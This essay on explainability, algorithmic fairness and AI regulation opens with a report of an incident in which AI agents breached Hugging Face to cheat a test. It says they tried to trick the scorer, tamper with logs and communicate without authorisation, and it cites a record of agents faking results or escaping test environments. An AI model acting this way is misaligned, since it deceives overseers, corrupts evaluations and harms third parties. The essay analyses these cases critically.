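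At first, investigators did not know whose agents they were dealing with. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

The early explanation for the attack was incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. But Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI similarly reports that most agents already had the required answer, but inferred from public documents about the test that the scorer would also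 check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This account depends heavily on what the agents wrote, and models often leave out things that influenced them. But other evidence supports OpenAI's view that agents took greater risks when they were stuck on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

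It is much harder to establish why the model had these tendencies. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the incident. It also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to cooperate. Both explanations are plausible, but a rise in a behaviour during training doesn't show what caused it. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour still appears.

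Outside investigators had little opportunity to do this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

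METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further and called for access and independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

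Such access would help most in finding out whether a repair has changed the model or only its surroundings, which can't be determined from the records. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the agents' behaviour was at fault as well as the barriers around them. Engineers can check a barrier by trying the same attack again, but to check the behaviour they would have to give a retrained model equally hopeless tasks and see whether it still tries to get past the barriers. A model that detects the test may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

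## When does an unexplained system hide discrimination?

A system's unfair treatment of a group is easier to overlook than a crash or a break-in, and it can continue for years before anyone compares enough results to notice. Opacity can make the cause harder to find, but in several well-documented cases the unfairness went unnoticed mainly because nobody with the necessary records had made the comparison.

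### Why leaving out race is not enough

Removing race from a model's inputs, as the bank did in the imaginary mortgage case, may not make the model ignore race, because other features can carry the same information. Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Three features (district, school and first language) each point to the right group for 80% of people, independently of one another. If one feature points to group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 4 to 1. If all three do, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

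A lending model can lower a group's scores even if nobody programs it to identify the group's members. If the lender's records show that members of group A repaid loans less often, perhaps because employers paid them less, training will lower the scores of people with similar features because this reduces the model's errors.

Removing every proxy is seldom practical. Kusner and Loftus (2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) give the example of a parole algorithm that leaves out ethnic origin but uses the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect racial bias in policing. Most data have some such bias, so developers may have to choose between biased data and no data. Deleting race from the records also prevents a lender from checking whether its model treats racial groups differently.

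### A health score that predicted cost

The quantity a model predicts can also be a proxy. American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The data were the algorithm scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

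The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

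The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Black and White patients with similar scores did go on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes.

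A simplified example shows why an accurate prediction of cost was a biased prediction of illness. If each illness adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's, a White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five each cost $12,000 a year. They get the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

An explanation of an individual score would probably not have revealed this disparity. A doctor might have learned from it, correctly, that a patient scored low because of low spending in the previous year, which sounds reasonable. The researchers found the disparity by comparing scores with health records, without examining how the model calculated them. To find the cause, they needed to know what the developers had trained the model to predict, but not its parameters.

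To test the remedy, they trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
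| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each level of the score.

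### Why COMPAS could be both fair and unfair

Comparing outcomes requires a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS reoffending score was biased against black defendants. The score wrongly labelled black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of the defendants labelled high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

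Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that one largely followed from the other. Her argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the score labels high risk.
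- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffend whom the score labels low risk.

They are related by the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The score correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p expresses this as a fraction of the people who do not reoffend.

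Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does. The FPR is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The numbers below assume 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
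| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its PPV (the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend) at 0.8, the score would have to miss 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%. If group B instead had the same error rates as group A, its PPV would fall to 0.5. The score can have equal PPVs and equal error rates in both groups only if their base rates are equal or in special cases, such as when it never wrongly flags anyone.

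In the Florida records Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Her figures imply false-positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. To equalise those rates without changing what a high-risk label meant, the score would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders.

No explanation of COMPAS could remove this conflict, because the identity contains only counts of people and outcomes. It applies equally to a neural network, a four-line rule list and a judge. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. People have to decide which errors matter most, which depends on what happens to those with a high score. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, people in group A who would not reoffend spend an average of 55 days longer in prison than those in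 group B. If the label leads to help with housing instead, the false positives do much less harm.

### Who knew what in Rotterdam

A welfare-fraud model in the Dutch city of Rotterdam was opaque and secret. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 people on benefits by their risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, sometimes with home visits. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including age, gender, language skills, missed appointments and case workers' comments on people's appearance. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

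Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that the city did not tell people when the model had selected them for investigation, and that even the investigators may not have known. Someone who doesn't know that a model was involved has no reason to ask for an explanation of it, or to suspect that others with similar features are being investigated too.

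Accenture, the consulting company that helped build the model, publicly promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a Rotterdam alderman said that there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city's code included a program to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. But the city told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never used the program.

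The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which examines the city's administration, made the model public in 2021. It found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system, and warned that features such as fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. The city stopped using the model that year. It later said its own assessments had found bias it could not remove.

In 2022, after long negotiations, Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included them in the code behind some charts. The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the model's scores. They ran similar tests for the other features. Women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch tended to get higher scores. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50%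 more accurate than choosing people at random.

But the journalists had no data on how often investigators found fraud in each group. They could show that women got higher scores than men, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often. They also had only the training data, which did not represent everyone on benefits in the city.

Buszydlik and colleagues identified five ways in which this system could have become unsafe, and concluded that even perfect explanations could reasonably have reduced only two of them. Explanations might have helped staff question the model's results and helped recipients complain. They would not have corrected the training data, which came from earlier investigations in which officials had chosen whom to examine. They also would not have told people that a model had selected them, or prevented repeated investigations of someone already cleared. In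 practice, the tools might not have helped much with complaints either, because some of the counterfactual explanations the researchers generated for the model required changes to as many as 70 features.

### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model similar to the one that revealed the asthma pattern in pneumonia records. It had only 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. The city also tested the model for bias before using it, and gave Lighthouse Reports the results by group.

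| Original model | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Sound applications that were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship by every measure in the table except the second. By that measure, it disadvantaged Dutch citizens, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the last measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

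The city then weighted the training cases differently according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. In tests this removed most of the bias against migrants, but it made the model worse for full-time parents. When the city used the new model on real applications for three months in 2023, the bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, but it did not find problems much more often than the city's staff had. Amsterdam abandoned it that November.

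Anyone could see how each of the 15 features affected a score, but the city could not tell from this how the model would treat new applicants. The city found out by counting errors in each group, which it could do because its staff had checked the applications and recorded the results.

### Which claims need an explanation?

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

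A claim of disparate impact can begin with statistics alone. Kusner and Loftus describe a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination at work. Under this rule, every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 25% of the women who apply, it should hire at least 20% of the men. Anyone with the numbers can check this, even if they can't explain how the hiring model works.

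Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, normally requires applicants to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. If they can show that the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer can then defend it as related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer needs evidence that the scores predict good work, but doesn't have to explain how the model calculates them. Applicants can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and model multiplicity makes it more likely that one exists.

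Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision, so statistics are seldom enough to prove it. If gender is one of a model's inputs, a tester can change it and see whether the score changes, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. A tester can't do this with race if race is not an input. An explanation might then show that the model relied on applicants' addresses, but not whether the developer included addresses in order to exclude black applicants. Emails and design documents would be better evidence of the developer's intent.

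Correcting a disparate impact can involve disparate treatment. Chouldechova suggests that courts could balance error rates by using a different high-risk threshold for each racial group. But two defendants with identical scores could then get different labels because of their race.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed Title VII, so people can still bring their own employment cases.

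The best-known case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is black and over 40, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary permission for other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim, because they shared the question of whether Workday's system for recommending applicants had a disparate impact on older people. The judge did not decide whether it did, and Workday denies that its software discriminates. Comparing recommendation rates by age could provide much of the evidence, but the applicants can't do that without Workday's or the employers' records.

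### What group statistics miss

Statistics are least informative about small groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 honest members of a small minority, or 20%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, so a tester could not reliably tell a serious bias from none. The problem is worse for people who belong to several groups at once. In Rotterdam, journalists tested the profile of a struggling single mother, which combined about five features. As Buszydlik and colleagues point out, 315 features already give 49,455 pairs, even if each feature has only one value of interest. If a tester checked every pair and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 2,500 pairs would look biased even if none were.

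Outcome data may also be missing or misleading. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a city doesn't know how many of the people it never investigated broke the rules. Records of reoffending include only the people police caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%, although the groups reoffend at the same rate. A test that relies on these records may count some correct predictions as false positives, more often for one group than for the other.

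Even complete data may not reveal the cause of a disparity. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining difference could come from other information in the score that is correlated with race. If police arrest black people more readily, the number of previous offences already includes part of the bias, so adjusting for previous offences could also hide some unfairness.

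Kusner and Loftus explain that different causes can produce exactly the same data. In their example, a person's country of origin affects both their religion and their chance of getting a work visa. Records alone might not show whether religion also affects the decision. An experiment can help. For example, a tester can submit two applications that differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's religion. If a model makes the decisions, the tester can easily run thousands of these comparisons. But the experiment changes one detail without changing the others that usually go with it, so it may underestimate the effect of discrimination.

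The right repair depends on the cause. Someone with only the hospital patients' scores and health records could have discovered that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They might then have tried adding features or using a more accurate model, but a more accurate prediction of cost would still have favoured patients on whom the health system spent more.

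## Where does the engineering question become a policy question?

Amsterdam could measure several kinds of unfairness in its welfare model, but the measurements could not tell the city which kind to reduce. Explanation raises a similar problem. When the most accurate model is one that nobody can read, someone must decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable one. The argument that this decision belongs to the public has four steps:

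1. Research can show which combinations of accuracy, simplicity and faithfulness are possible.
2. Research can't show which of them to choose.
3. The choice puts risks on people who took no part in it.
4. A public authority should therefore make the choice, or supervise whoever makes it.

### From a trade-off to a public choice

Researchers have not finished the first task. Bell (2022) describes a dispute over whether accuracy and explainability conflict. Where they don't, as seems to be the case for many tables of data, a readable model is no less accurate and there is little to decide. Researchers can also rule out any model that is worse than another in every respect, which leaves a real choice only among the remaining models.

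Suppose 500 of a hospital's patients have a disease. An opaque model finds 450 of them and a readable one finds 425. But the opaque model may have a hidden fault, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, that would make it miss another 100. Doctors would have spotted and corrected the same fault in the readable model. If the chance of such a fault is p, the opaque model finds 450 − 100p patients on average, which is more than 425 as long as p is below 25%.

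Research may help the hospital estimate p. But even if the hospital knew p was 10%, an average of 440 against 425 would not settle the matter, because the 100 patients at risk might all have asthma. The hospital would still have to decide whether it is fair to expose one group to that risk for the benefit of everyone else, which an experiment cannot determine.

The patients had no say in which model the hospital bought, just as defendants don't choose the model that scores their risk and pedestrians don't choose the software in a driverless car. Someone who picks a translation app for her own letters bears most of the risk herself, so the case for public authority over that choice is much weaker. Where the risk falls on others, officials can decide who may choose a model and what that person or company must test and disclose, without picking each model themselves.

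### Could markets and courts make the choice?

Perhaps markets and liability could deal with opaque models as they do with other products, and faster than a legislature that knows little about them. Buyers rather than legislators decide how much accuracy to pay for in a wristwatch, and a company that sells a dangerous product may have to pay damages.

Markets work best when the buyer bears the risk and can judge the product. When a hospital buys a sepsis alarm, its patients bear the risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's alarm before an outside test showed how many cases it missed. When a city buys a fraud model, the risk falls on people who can't go elsewhere. In these cases, competition may reward a low price more than a low error rate.

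Liability has a different weakness: the injured person usually has to prove what went wrong. Suppose a fault will do £100,000 of damage and would cost £50,000 to repair. If the model is so opaque that victims can prove their case only one time in ten, the company expects to pay £10,000 and has no financial reason to make the repair. If the law presumed that the model was at fault unless the company showed otherwise, victims might win eight times in ten, and the company would expect to pay £80,000, more than the cost of the repair. Liability could therefore give companies much of the incentive to repair faults, but this depends on the rules of proof, which are also a public choice, made by a legislature or a court.

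O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that American rules requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit created a market for tools designed to comply with them. Drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, he also explains that accountability requires someone to supply information about a system, a forum to judge it, and consequences that follow. If a developer supplies the information, judges the system and decides the consequences itself, nobody outside the company can force it to change.

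### Objectives that nobody had spelled out

Institutions often avoid choosing between conflicting aims, but automation makes the choice harder to avoid. Coyle and Weller (2020) point out in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* that policymakers have to give a learned model an explicit objective, which can expose trade-offs they had left vague. The public may then have to debate how much weight each aim should get.

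Coyle, a professor of public policy, gives an example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. A government can set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back, but it has to decide before a model can choose between applicants. Suppose two firms each want £1 million, and a loan would save every job at either. The first employs 50 people and has a 60% chance of repaying, while the second employs 20 and has a 90% chance. Lending to the first would lose £400,000 on average, and lending to the second £100,000. Ranking the first firm higher means accepting an extra £300,000 in expected losses to save 30 more jobs, which values each job at £10,000 or more. Officials who chose the same firm by hand would make the same trade-off without having to write down the figure.

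Coyle thinks this vagueness is often useful. People who disagree about whether prison should punish or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines, and she doubts that forcing them to state their ultimate aims would end the conflict. But a vague aim leaves the choice to whichever official handles the case, and it hides the trade-off from people who might object to it.

In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school exams, the British government used an algorithm to help set grades and to prevent grade inflation. According to Coyle, it had not made the second aim public, so statisticians had no chance to warn it. Teachers estimated each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm then adjusted the grades, mainly to match the school's results in earlier years. This penalised the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were left out, which spared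 many private schools. The government abandoned the results within days.

Once the government published the algorithm, outsiders could see how it worked and that keeping each school's results stable conflicted with being fair to each pupil. Someone still had to decide which mattered more, and the case shows that a government can choose badly. Coyle and Weller consider the accountability of organisations that use models one of the hardest problems in this area, and it is not a technical problem.

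### What Rao's theorem means for a legislator

Rao extends his result that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere into a theorem about regulation. He argues that no legal framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow, and negligible error in those explanations.

A law that demanded a complete, exact and readable account of every model would therefore ban all models above a certain complexity. A legislator who wants such a ban should say so. Rao describes three alternatives: limiting how complex models may be, accepting explanations with a stated amount of error, or no longer requiring that people can follow the explanations. He recommends that a rule specify who needs the explanation, which inputs it must cover and how much error it may contain.

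The theorem guarantees only one wrong case, so it rules out much less than its wording suggests. If the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, the minimum error in Rao's proof is practically zero, because a wrong score can be as close to the true one as we like. He claims that the error must become significant as models grow more complex, but his proof doesn't show this. Complexity is also not the same as capability, since a long list of random numbers is complex but useless. A law could still entitle a refused applicant to one true reason for the refusal.

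Rao also presents stricter error limits for riskier uses as a mathematical result, though his proof starts by assuming that riskier uses need them. Many legislators would share that assumption, but it is a judgement about risk that the mathematics doesn't establish.

### When good results leave the cause unknown

Some uncertainty would remain even if everyone could read the model. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show that accurate predictions may not identify the process that produced the outcomes. If o is what we observe and z is a hidden cause, then

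probability of o and z = probability of o × probability of z given o

We can use the records to determine only the first factor on the right. Without further assumptions, many different values of the second factor fit the records equally well.

Suppose a city records 1,000 cases of a disease. There may have been 2,000 infections, of which doctors detected half, or 10,000, of which they detected a tenth. A model could predict the recorded cases perfectly under either assumption, so the city would need a survey that tested people at random, rather than more records of the same kind, to find out which is correct. The survey may not be necessary if the city would take the same action in both cases, but it is if the city would close schools only for the larger outbreak.

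The same gap appears when an employer uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer may treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, but people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. Publishing the model's formula would not show which explanation is right for a particular applicant. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that an institution should have to justify what it claims to know about a person before acting on it.

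### Forbid opaque models, or judge them by results?

People who want the public to have a say still disagree about what to require. The strictest proposal is to forbid opaque models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin's version forbids them only where a readable model performs equally well, so it gives up very little. A complete ban would also apply where the readable model performs worse. Its supporters can argue that tests can measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but nobody can measure in advance the harm that an opaque model's hidden faults will do. A society may reasonably accept a small known loss to avoid an unknown and perhaps much larger one.

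A ban must also define what it forbids. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, quotes a definition from Selbst and Barocas, who call a system inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". A list of four rules is clearly acceptable under this definition. The hospital model with more than 4,000 terms might be inscrutable to a doctor but readable to a statistician who had a month to study it.

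A ban may also have serious drawbacks, particularly for medical images. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that readable models are useful where they suit the task, but warn that such models may be less accurate in medicine. They want lawmakers to face this trade-off instead of requiring post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a decision is made and which they call "fool's gold". Different explanations can fit the same decision, and none of them may give the actual reasons for it. A law requiring them could therefore force companies to produce explanations without making anyone better informed.

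The alternative is to accept an opaque model once tests have shown that it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this approach by pointing to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A randomised trial can show that a treatment helps without showing why. Mukundan and colleagues agree that the same is true of AI, but stress that a trial provides evidence only about the outcome it measured, in the setting where it took place.

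In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, those with access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice, but once they lost access, they did worse than the control group. In another study, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. A regulator who looked only at the practice scores, or only at the models' own answers, would have reached the wrong conclusion in either case.

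The comparison with drugs has other limits. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a company may update its model every month. A patient can usually refuse a drug, and she and her doctor want the same thing, but a prisoner can't refuse a parole score. Even if a trial showed that using the score reduces reoffending overall, he could still ask why his score justifies keeping him in prison.

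### Reasons that a person can contest

The prisoner's question suggests a third approach, which is to require reasons that people can challenge. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an applicant who agrees that her employment record is accurate but disputes that it shows a lack of integrity. A right to correct her data would not help her. She needs to know what the employer inferred and to be able to appeal to a reviewer who can override the model's output. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to justify the inference, because she can't be expected to disprove a claim about her character.

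Someone challenging a decision can also supply facts that the model lacks, such as the reason for a career break. This approach requires less than a full explanation of the model, so the proofs about length and computing time are mostly no obstacle. But if the stated reason for the decision comes from a post-hoc method, the person appealing may argue against something that played no part in the decision.

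O'Shaughnessy also warns that explanations can shift the work of getting a remedy onto individuals. If a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them appeal successfully, 950 still have the wrong result, and they may include the people with the least time and money. Giving people reasons they can contest is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model, though it may uncover errors that testing missed.

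### Should development wait for understanding?

A fourth approach would give researchers time to improve the options. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He was willing to bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but thought that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If democracies had a one- or two-year lead over China, they could use part of it to improve interpretability first.

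By Amodei's own estimates, a two-year delay would move a system due in 2027 to 2029, but the MRI for AI models might not be ready until sometime between 2030 and 2035. The delay would be long enough only if research moved faster, as Anthropic hoped when it set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei opposed making these inspections mandatory at that stage because nobody knew what the law should require.

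By September 2026, Amodei was calling on companies to slow improvements in AI capability generally so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his reasons were AI's growing ability to develop better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted companies to use the extra time for interpretability, testing and other safety work. In November he proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

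OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. It is reasonable to suspect the motive, since a rule that slows everyone may protect the leading companies, but that doesn't show the proposal is wrong. A more serious difficulty is that delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

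Extra time also won't determine who gets to see the results. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, objects that Amodei never says who he would explain the models to. She quotes his admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators would partly address this objection. A slowdown at the most advanced companies would not help people whom a bank or a court already scores with an older, much simpler model.

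### Are people any easier to explain?

Judges and doctors can't describe what happens in their brains when they make decisions, so requiring explanations only for models' decisions may look like a double standard. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that people mostly interpret human action through folk psychology, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. By that standard, it is unreasonable to demand an account of every parameter in a model, and a statement of the main factors might be enough.

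The charge is partly right. People's stated reasons can be rationalisations, and their decisions can be worse than a model's. Coyle cites an estimate that letting an algorithm decide on bail would cut the American prison population by 40% without increasing reoffending. That figure must refer to prisoners awaiting trial, since she says they make up only about a third of all prisoners. Mukundan and colleagues agree that human procedures need equal scrutiny. A fair test would compare a model with the people it would replace rather than with a perfect decision-maker.

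We use a judge's reasons for more than predicting what the judge will do. Babic and Cohen point out that we usually need to know people's motives before we can blame or praise them, and post-hoc explanations often can't show why a model produced its output. Lawyers can also challenge a judge's reasons on appeal and cite them in later cases.

The comparison also fails when one model replaces many people. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, although each lender's error rate is the same. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but they don't all refuse the same people. Similarly, a teacher with a grudge can lower the grades of one class,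 while the British algorithm lowered many thousands of grades at once.

Copying a model also lowers the cost of scrutinising each decision. A £1 million audit of a model that makes a million decisions costs £1 per decision, and nobody would spend £1 million auditing a single loan officer. Testers can also run a model twice on cases that differ in one detail, whereas a judge would remember the first case when hearing the second. A repair to the model also reaches every copy. It is consistent to demand more evidence about a widely copied model than about one official, because the model's mistakes do more harm and each of its decisions costs less to check.

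## What explanations does the law demand, and can they be given?

Some laws already give people a right to reasons they can contest. In the European Union and the United States, a company that refuses someone credit usually has to explain why, even if it used a complicated model. None of these laws requires a complete explanation of how a model works, but it is hard to ensure that the stated reasons are the factors that determined the model's output, and to find someone who can check.

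### Did Europe create a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

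Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the law's introduction, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding. Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR created such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2016), partly because legislators had removed the right from the binding articles before passing the law. On their reading, people could learn how a system works in general but not the reasons for a decision against them, so a lender could send every refused applicant the same information.

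In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) thought the argument over the label "right to explanation" distracted people from what the GDPR's articles require. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that an explanation was the right remedy, since people harmed by a decision mostly want it corrected.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

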